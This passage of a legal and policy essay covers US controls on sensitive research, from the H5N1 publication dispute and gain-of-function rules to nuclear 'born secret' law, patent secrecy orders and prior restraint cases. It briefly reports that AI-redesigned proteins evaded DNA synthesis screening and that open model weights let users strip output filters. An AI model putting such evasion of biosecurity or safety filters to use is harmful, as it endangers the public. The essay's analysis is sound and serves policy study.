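Section 215 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 extended the ban for only one year. Negotiators removed broader provisions from the bill, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported, including one that would have barred lead researchers on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years. A few weeks later, the department announced its own wider restrictions and told officials to make yearly checks of every fundamental research award with security conditions and at least a quarter of the rest, according to AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026).

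Under the Department of War's guide for reviewing proposals, officials must require precautions if a key researcher has written a paper in the past five years with someone affiliated with a listed institution. They use the lists in force when they review the proposal, so a professor who published with a Fudan physicist in 2023 may face extra conditions in 2026, even if Fudan was not listed when they wrote the paper. Officials cannot reject her proposal solely because of the co-authorship, and the guide calls international collaboration "an important mechanism" for progress in fundamental research.

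The National Science Foundation decided to follow the department and, in a letter of 8 July 2026, announced a ban on collaborations with entities on twelve lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Senior researchers on the foundation's awards would also be unable to hold positions at listed institutions or accept research support from them during an award. The foundation planned to apply the policy from 1 October, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*.

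This was a large change from the case-by-case assessment that JASON had recommended two years earlier. Its legal basis is also less obvious than that of the Section 1286 ban, which Congress applied only to defence funding. The foundation could cite the security powers in its founding statute, or argue that it is only choosing which projects to support.

### The order to 30 universities

In August 2026 the Defense Department ordered 30 universities to review their ties with listed institutions and with organisations connected to rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded language and culture programmes. The universities had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, end problematic partnerships and report by 31 August. Those that failed to comply could lose eligibility for future federal research funding.

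The order gave them about two weeks. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* named Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins among the recipients and reported that the department had not explained why it chose these 30. It also noted that losing defence grants could close whole research groups.

The department said it wanted to protect publicly funded research from theft and unauthorised technology transfer. Part of the evidence for its policy came from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* cites about 1,400 research papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that involved collaboration with Chinese entities. More than 700 of them had partners affiliated with China's defence research and industrial base.

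The collaborations were common, but these figures don't measure how much useful technology China gained. The papers are public, so Chinese engineers could have read them even if no Chinese scientist had helped write them. The better argument for a partner ban is that collaborators get more than the paper. They learn which experiments failed, see results months early and pick up practical skills, which were the Corson panel's main worry in 1982. A partner ban can reduce this without restricting publication.

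The universities objected to the department's approach. *Pentagon pushes 'zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026) quoted Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, who said the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped develop the first list, and she said most council members had since moved away from partnerships with the listed institutions. She also worried that the department would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

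University associations had made a broader argument the previous autumn, when they opposed the SAFE Research Act. AAU and APLU (2025) wrote to Congress that working with foreign scientists shows Americans where other countries, including China, are ahead. An American laboratory that cuts these ties may learn about an important advance only when the paper appears. The associations also quoted the Defense Department's August 2025 guidance, which said that attempts to constrain open research "are likely to be counterproductive". They supported bans on some collaborations but preferred to assess each project separately.

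Donovan adds that a researcher who is refused a grant still has the idea and can look for money elsewhere, including abroad. His main example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s and who then led China's missile programme. The case shows the risk of driving out talented people, but deportation is much harsher than refusing to fund a joint project, and most researchers who lose one grant will probably apply for another.

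All 30 universities complied. According to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), the reviews led to more than 80 termination-related actions. Some were precautionary and involved organisations not on the Section 1286 list. The department praised seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, for doing more than it required. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants has little reason to defend one small partnership, so the ban may end many collaborations that the rules still allow.

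## The 2012 bird flu papers and later rules for hazardous biology

In 2011, two scientific journals received papers describing methods that some officials and scientists thought were too dangerous to publish. The research was unclassified, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had helped pay for it. The papers therefore fitted neither half of the open-or-classified rule well.

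The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus. People rarely catch it, and almost always from birds, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it by 2011 had died. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Until then, scientists had been unsure whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The finding gave health officials a reason to prepare for a pandemic, but details of how the teams altered the virus might help someone start one.

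### The advice to publish without the methods

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced on 20 December that the board had advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The government would look for a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them.

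The advice was not binding, so it did not break the rule in NSDD-189 against restricting unclassified research. Officials could have tried to classify the work, but Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September, and his manuscript came from a Dutch hospital. Classification would also have kept the details from those who needed them most, such as staff at flu laboratories in Vietnam and Indonesia, who had no US security clearances.

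### Why limited sharing failed

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought Fouchier, Kawaoka and other experts together in Geneva. According to Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, they concluded that redaction was unworkable and called for full publication. They discussed giving the details only to selected scientists, but thought such a system would take time and need wider consultation. Someone would have to decide which laboratories qualified, and a government whose laboratories were refused might stop sharing its own virus samples.

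American export law was another obstacle. CTV News reported that withholding information for security reasons triggered export controls, which would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. The results would become subject to the EAR once the authors agreed to withhold them.

If Kawaoka had removed the methods from his paper, he would probably have needed a licence to email them to a surveillance laboratory in Hanoi, because the Commerce Control List covered both H5N1 and the technology for producing it. Fouchier's methods could have raised the same problem if NIH or *Science*, which is based in Washington, had sent them abroad from the United States.

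The Commerce Department could have issued licences, so "impossible" may be too strong. But it would have had to approve recipients in many countries, perhaps including their foreign staff, quickly enough to be useful during an outbreak.

If NIH had kept the methods on file in order to distribute them, it might have had no secure legal ground for refusing a request from a member of the public under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which can refuse only if one of nine exemptions applies. The national security exemption covers only properly classified records. Agencies had also used an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold sensitive unclassified material, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in March 2011 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, a case about maps of explosives stores. The exemption for confidential commercial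 information did not fit academic research well.

Classifying the methods would have solved this problem but prevented the sharing. Congress could have exempted such papers from disclosure by law, or a private organisation could have held them, since the Act applies only to federal agencies. Either would have been hard to arrange in a few weeks. That July, the Congressional Research Service (2012) listed export control and limited access to research results among the issues for Congress.

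### The reversal of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone misuse the research in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that wild viruses would evolve the same way as the laboratory ones, or that the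 information would help existing surveillance much.

It is unclear how much the scientific evidence had changed. The board had received clarifications from the authors, unpublished data and a classified briefing, but Charatsis infers that the revisions were limited, mainly removing some terminology and emphasising the benefits of the research. CTV News reported that one member said the board would have preferred to keep its advice on redaction. If other members felt the same, some votes for publication may have reflected the lack of a legal way to share any redacted details, more than confidence that the papers were safe.

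*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Publication was consistent with NSDD-189 because the research was unclassified. However, the whole NSABB warned that results too risky for wide publication would probably appear soon. It urged the government to create a "practical and secure mechanism" for sharing such results with people who needed them. The board returned to the subject in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*, but no general mechanism appears to have followed.

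### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law designed for the purpose, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to the EU's dual-use regulation, which covered H5N1 and the technology for producing it. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier would need a permit to send the detailed information outside the EU, as reported in CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.)

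Fouchier at first refused to seek a Dutch export licence for his H5N1 paper. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he sent the paper without a licence.

On 23 April the Dutch government invited thirty experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, to a meeting in The Hague. Fouchier applied under protest for an export licence the next day and received it three days later. In the letter announcing the licence, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2012), the responsible minister wrote that he had taken into account the American board's advice and the US government's decision to accept it.

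Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court. The EU regulation exempted "basic scientific research", but not work with a mainly practical aim. Fouchier argued that his team was studying the general genetic principles behind airborne spread, and that the work was in the public domain because it relied on published techniques and known mutations.

In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, and that known techniques could still produce new, controlled results. The court read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also held that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*).

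The ruling is open to criticism because most experiments involve making something happen, so a court that looks only at the immediate task could call almost any of them practical. Making a virus spread between ferrets may be a practical task, but a scientist can do it to learn a general principle. However, Fouchier had weakened his case by also promoting the work as useful for surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. Many scientists do the same, because funders want to know what their research is for. An exemption that depends on having no practical aim may therefore penalise researchers for promising practical benefits in their grant applications.

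In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment without deciding who was right. Fouchier had received an unconditional licence, so winning could not have helped him, and the court would not rule simply to settle future cases. It found that the lower court should not have heard the case either.

The appeal left open whether the H5N1 work was basic scientific research and whether a government may require a licence for a scientific manuscript. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that scientists were commonly thought to still have to apply for one. A researcher who disagreed would have to go to court before obtaining a licence instead of afterwards. As far as he knew, neither court had considered publication in a Dutch journal that foreigners could read online.

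It is also unclear how the government would apply the requirement consistently. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on pathogens on the EU list. The Dutch academy of sciences proposed an advisory committee to tell scientists early in a project whether they would need a permit, but the government rejected a separate committee in 2015, Erasmus Magazine reported.

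Fouchier needed a licence in the Netherlands because he intended to publish, which would have helped him under the American rules. But Dutch officials had a legal way to approve the release of a hazardous paper, and they used it within three days. The American system had no equivalent way to share only part of a paper.

### Dual-use research rules, 2012 to 2025

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the US government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning life sciences research that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a pathogen easier to spread. The agency and the researcher would then agree on precautions. If these were not enough, the agency could classify the work in accordance with NSDD-189, end the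 funding, or ask the researcher to redact a paper voluntarily. The policy therefore kept the rule that research is either open or classified, with voluntary redaction as the only step in between.

A second policy, in 2014, made universities responsible for finding such research themselves. A committee at each institution had to review the work and write a plan to reduce its risks, including how the researchers would communicate their results. That October the government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in December 2017, after adopting a process for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

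The Biden administration combined these policies in May 2024 into one that covered more pathogens and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in countries of concern such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. (Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The order applied to work that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.)

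The new policy arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late. The table shows which stage of research each measure controls.

| Measure | Funding | Conduct | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 policy | Agency can refuse or end a grant | Agreed precautions | Voluntary redaction or classification |
| 2014 policy | Institution can lose funds for breaking the rules | Review by a university committee | Communication plan |
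| 2024 policy | Agency review before the riskiest projects start | Wider university review | Communication plan |
| 2025 order | Bans and suspensions | Suspended work must stop | No direct control |
| 2026 policy | Ban on the riskiest research | Duty to stop and report | Possible grant conditions |

### The position in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) abandons fixed lists of pathogens. It bars federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible and changing the species it can infect, so an agency would probably have to refuse to fund the H5N1 projects today.

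Research that only might reach one of these outcomes can still receive funding, but a new independent board must first review it to ensure the ban does not cover it. If a funded project unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of banned research, the lead scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. A scientist or university that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. Institutions must also accept that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, which makes it easier to sue them for false claims.

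Agencies were still implementing the policy in late 2026. One passage gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that also receive federal life sciences money must monitor and report that research.

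The policy has much less on publication. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as "not intended to impede" researchers' ability to publish. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took, and editors "could consider" stricter review of risky papers. But a project's risk plan may include "information sharing management", such as telling a journal about the work before submission, and the funding agency can make such measures a condition of the grant.

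One sentence in the policy seems to impose a broader restriction by requiring research institutions to "avoid public release of information compromising national security". If this applied to scientific papers, it would restrict the reporting of unclassified research. NSDD-189 allows such restrictions only where a statute provides for them. The sentence probably has a narrower meaning, because it follows instructions about universities' own oversight and the policy uses similar words for the review board's annual reports. The sentence does not mention NSDD-189 or explain how it relates to that directive.

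The 2026 policy deals with the H5N1 problem mainly by stopping the research before it produces a paper. In 2012 the advisory board had recommended earlier review, which makes sense because research that is never done produces no methods to withhold. But reviewers cannot foresee every result. Van der Bruggen recalled that Fouchier's team was surprised by its success, even though its safety precautions had been approved years earlier. A scientist who makes such a discovery now has to stop work and tell the agency, but the policy gives her no way to share the details with selected colleagues abroad. It also leaves the export regulations unchanged, so if she agrees not to publish the details, she may still need licences to send them to those colleagues.

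### Tiered access to data from AI-assisted biology

The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including using AI to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a group of agencies will monitor work that combines AI and biology. For now, scientists who find something hazardous through computational research mostly have to decide for themselves what to release.

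Wittmann and colleagues faced this decision with *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which *Science* published in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a known toxin or pathogen. The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that the screening software missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, they worked confidentially with the software's developers on a fix. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to still work, although the team did not make the proteins to test them.

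The published paper explains the weakness and the repair in general terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code, which the authors divided into tiers by hazard. Researchers can apply for access by stating their identity, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on use and confidentiality before receiving anything. The arrangement also provides for lifting restrictions when the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to run the arrangement.

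This is close to what the advisory board wanted in 2012. It avoids one of the obstacles, the Freedom of Information Act, because IBBIS is not a federal agency and nobody can use the act to demand its files. The researchers also had time to make the arrangements before publication, whereas the H5N1 papers were already in public dispute.

Export law could still be a problem. Data that an American company deliberately withholds from publication are generally subject to the EAR, even when it shares them with a nonprofit in Geneva. This matters little if the data are EAR99. But if they count as technology for producing a listed toxin, the committee's approval would not replace a licence, and IBBIS might need permission to pass them to some applicants. A university laboratory with less legal support than Microsoft might find this harder to manage.

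The system also depends on trust in a small group of people. IBBIS employed one of the paper's authors, so it was not entirely independent of the research. A rejected applicant has no obvious court or agency to appeal to, and a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against someone abroad who leaks the data. These weaknesses matter less for a single set of files than they would if many journals adopted the same model.

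*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed a more general system for grading new biological data. Its "biosecurity data levels" are modelled on the biosafety levels that determine how laboratories handle pathogens. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small share of new data that could help an AI model learn what makes a virus more dangerous, and approved researchers could still use these data in secure computing systems.

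The argument for controlling data is that AI models learn poorly about subjects missing from their training data. Partly for this reason, the developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. But once the missing data are published, anyone can add them to a model whose weights are public. Controls therefore work best on data that do not yet exist, and scientists would have to accept them before knowing how useful the results will be. Laboratories in countries that do not adopt the controls could also publish similar data.

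The proposal is voluntary unless governments or funders adopt it. The US government has set related DNA screening requirements for the researchers it funds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable but recommends that Congress extend it, because it does not cover companies or private laboratories without federal grants.

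## Whether the government can make privately produced knowledge secret

The government cannot use funding conditions to keep a discovery secret if the discoverer never took federal money. Suppose a small company uses its own money to find a way to detect submerged submarines in commercial satellite photographs. It has no government contracts, and none of its staff has a security clearance. The Navy would want the method kept secret, but whether it can require this depends on what the discovery is about, whether the company applies for a patent and whom the company wants to tell.

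| Law | Private discoveries it covers | What triggers the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13526 | None, unless the government gains ownership or control | An official's decision to classify |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy | On the government's reading, the information's existence |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Any invention in a US patent application | An order from the Patent Office |
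| ITAR and EAR | Information about listed items | Sharing it with a foreign person |

### The limits of the executive order

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify information on a broad range of subjects, including weapons systems, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. However, it applies only to information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The submarine method has obvious military importance, but the company owns it and produced it for itself, so no official can classify it.

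The Navy could get around this by buying the method. Under the Defense Department's security rules for contractors, privately developed information can become classified if it draws on classified information the contractor already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. The Navy could also offer the company a contract with a secrecy agreement. Courts enforce such agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his profits from a book he had not submitted for review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified.

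If the company simply sends the Navy a description of its method, the Navy can classify its own analysis, but that probably would not stop the company from discussing the method.

The government's power to classify research done under a federal grant is less certain. Under the order, a grantee who produces something she believes needs classification must protect it and send it to an interested agency, which has 30 days to decide. But JASON doubted whether grant-funded results count as created for the government under the CUI rules, and the same doubt applies to classification. An agency can settle the question in the grant agreement.

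The order bars officials from classifying basic research "not clearly related to the national security." This protects most basic science, but not a basic discovery with a clear military use. A scientist who thinks an official has ignored this rule cannot sue under the order, because it creates no rights that private people can enforce.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies to data whether or not the government owns it. Its category of Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

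Lawyers often call such information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it is classified from the moment of its creation, even if an undergraduate works it out alone. The phrase does not appear in the Act, and the government bases its reading on the words "all data". No appeals court has decided whether the Constitution allows the Act to apply to people who never had access to government secrets.

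The government has occasionally used this power on private work. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

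Communicating Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or has reason to believe that somebody would use the data that way. The maximum sentence is life in prison with that intent and ten years without it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

### Nuclear answers from AI systems

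An AI system could produce Restricted Data even if its developer had never seen a secret document. Suppose a physics student asks a chatbot how a hydrogen bomb works, and the chatbot combines several published facts into a correct account of a design principle that is still secret. On the government's reading of the Act, that answer would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the student's screen. An answer that only repeated facts the government had declassified would not be Restricted Data.

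Neither the student nor the developer could easily tell the difference. The Energy Department publishes a list of what it has declassified, but its detailed guides to what remains secret are themselves classified. A wrong answer might also count as Restricted Data if it contained one correct secret idea. A developer that tests its own model therefore needs help from officials with clearances, and its testers might create Restricted Data if they succeed.

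Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went to the government for this help. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the company had been working with the National Nuclear Security Administration since April 2024 to test Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic and the agency later built a classifier, an AI system that sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

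Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier is pointless if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is fair for a model that can only repeat its training data, but weaker for one that can reason about physics, because Phillips had no access to secrets either.

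Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that a court would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if the model had drawn only on public sources. In practice this means its developer, because a model cannot be a defendant. They suggest that prosecutors could use a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks to show that the developer had reason to expect harm.

This argument is more convincing for an injunction than for a criminal conviction. A judge could order a developer to block certain answers without deciding that anyone had committed a crime. To convict the developer, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what its staff knew or had reason to believe about an answer that perhaps none of them had read, and a general warning that models may become dangerous would be weak evidence of this.

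The student probably commits no crime by reading the answer, because acquiring Restricted Data is an offence only if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Posting it online is riskier, because he could be guilty if he had reason to believe that someone would misuse it.

Zhang and Henderson think that if a company runs its model on its own servers and can filter out nuclear answers, only the outputs might be Restricted Data. If the company publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, users can remove the filters. The weights themselves might then be Restricted Data if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from them, and the company could not recall the copies that others had downloaded.

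### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to all inventions, including those made entirely with private money, but only through the patent system. The Patent Office screens applications and refers sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed annually for as long as it thinks the national interest requires.

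The mildest type of secrecy order mainly prevents exports and lets the inventor disclose the idea for legitimate business purposes in the United States. Another type treats the patent application as classified, and a general order covers most other cases. Anyone who wilfully violates an order can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to two years.

The number of orders has grown quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 5,915 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2020 and 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies obtained 45 new orders in 2020 and 356 in 2024, including 168 from the Navy and 113 from the Air Force. The figures don't include a reason for the increase, but 145 of the 2024 orders were of the mild export type. In the talk *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) gave a total of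 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

Most secrecy orders concern inventions with some government connection. The Patent Office calls orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders. It issued 76 of them from fiscal 2020 to 2024, about 11% of all new orders. It issued none in 2024, but Hansen counted 18 in 2025.

The submarine company can avoid the Act by keeping its method as a trade secret or publishing it instead of applying for a patent. Many scientific discoveries never appear in patent applications, because nobody can patent a law of nature or a mathematical result. The Act is therefore most effective at restricting inventors who want exclusive commercial rights and has little effect on people who want to publish.

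An inventor who receives a secrecy order can petition the Patent Office to lift it, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides it. She can also claim compensation. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, this is difficult because she must prove her losses, but the order stops her from showing the invention to the customers and investors who could establish its value.

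The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought John Doe orders might be particularly vulnerable under the First Amendment, but knew of no court challenge. In 2009 the government imposed a secrecy order on Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had applied for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, according to Rehan's *Breaking Silence* (2026). They sued the Air Force in 2014, arguing partly that the order was a prior restraint on speech. The government lifted the order in January 2015. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy* lists a settlement that December for $63,000, which left the constitutional question undecided.

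### The First Amendment test for prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication. Courts distrust it more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the government objected to. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order against a scandal-mongering newspaper, but suggested that the government could block publication of the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

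The leading case on national security is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), usually called the Pentagon Papers case. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its unsigned opinion held that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against its validity, and that the government had not justified this one.

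The Court's opinion in New York Times Co. v. United States did not explain what would justify an injunction against publication, and all nine justices wrote separately. Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Stewart, whose opinion Justice White joined. Stewart would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justices Black and Douglas would have allowed almost none. Several justices also stressed that Congress had passed no law authorising the injunction, which left open whether a court could grant one if Congress had. The Court also did not decide whether the government could prosecute the newspapers after they published.

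Licensing schemes face a somewhat different test. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Later cases also required clear standards, so that officials could not refuse permission merely because they disliked the speech. Licensing rules that apply regardless of content do not need all these safeguards.

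Mark and Scher (2025) use this distinction in *Governing AI R&D* to assess two proposals for controlling dangerous AI. They think a law requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model could survive as an "administrative" prior restraint if it had proper procedures. A law that classified private AI research would be a "classic" prior restraint, and the government would have to meet Stewart's test. The government would find that hard for most research papers, because a published method usually needs much more work before it causes any damage.

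The Navy would have the same difficulty with the submarine company. It could argue that publication would endanger submarine crews almost at once, a danger closer to the troop ship example than the danger from publishing most science. But it would have no statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on, and it would have to show that an adversary could use the method quickly.

### United States v. Progressive

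In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article that explained the science of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had researched it by interviewing scientists and collecting public information. The government said the danger came from ideas that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another".

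Judge Robert Warren of a federal trial court in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction in March. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, because Morland's article concerned a working weapon and the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorised injunctions. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, and that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly forbidding it would only limit what the magazine could print.

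This reasoning stretches the word "immediate". A country with the article would still have needed years of engineering, and an atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb. Warren in effect accepted a less immediate danger because the possible disaster was so large. Another judge might do the same for a paper on a pandemic virus, but the Supreme Court has never approved that approach.

The government also had difficulty keeping the information secret. During the case, a researcher found a government report containing sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In September, while the appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from a California programmer that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article. Because the appeals court never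 ruled, the lower court's decision is not binding precedent, and whether the "born secret" reading is constitutional remains unsettled.

### The Justice Department's opinions on the ITAR

While the government was defending nuclear secrecy in court, its lawyers doubted that the ITAR could control private science. The Justice Department's 1978 opinion on cryptography concluded that the rules gave officials too much discretion and gave scientists no prompt way to challenge them in court. But the opinion said that a narrower requirement to submit cryptography papers before publication might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and the safeguards from *Freedman*.

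In a 1981 opinion that followed the *Edler* decision, the Justice Department accepted licensing for Americans who directly help a foreign enterprise but not for people who simply publish. In 1984, after the State Department had revised the regulations, the Justice Department still thought that some applications of them could be unconstitutional. These opinions are advice within the executive branch and do not bind judges, but a scientist could cite them in court, and the government would have to explain why its own lawyers were wrong.

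### Encryption source code in court

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit tested the department's advice. In the same 1996 ruling that found the academic exemption vague, the trial judge held that licensing encryption software under the ITAR was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the State Department had no deadline for deciding and no duty to defend a refusal in court. President Clinton moved most encryption to the EAR soon afterwards, and the judge reached the same conclusion about the new rules.

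In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel emphasised that its decision was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The full court withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case. Commerce relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

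Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, brought a similar case. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and law. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence but would need one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

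However, the court said that judges must consider what the code can do. A rule aimed at what software does can be upheld if it serves an important government interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The government can meet this standard much more easily than Stewart's test. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under the relaxed rules, so it never decided whether the old ones were valid.

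A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit applied that easier test. It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A scientist's written explanation of a dangerous result therefore has stronger protection than a program that puts it into practice.

### The Defense Distributed litigation

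In May 2013 Cody Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, posted files for making a plastic pistol with a 3D printer. Within days, the State Department told the company to take them down while it decided whether they were ITAR technical data. People had already downloaded the files many thousands of times. About two years later, after Wilson had sued, the department answered that some of the files needed its approval.

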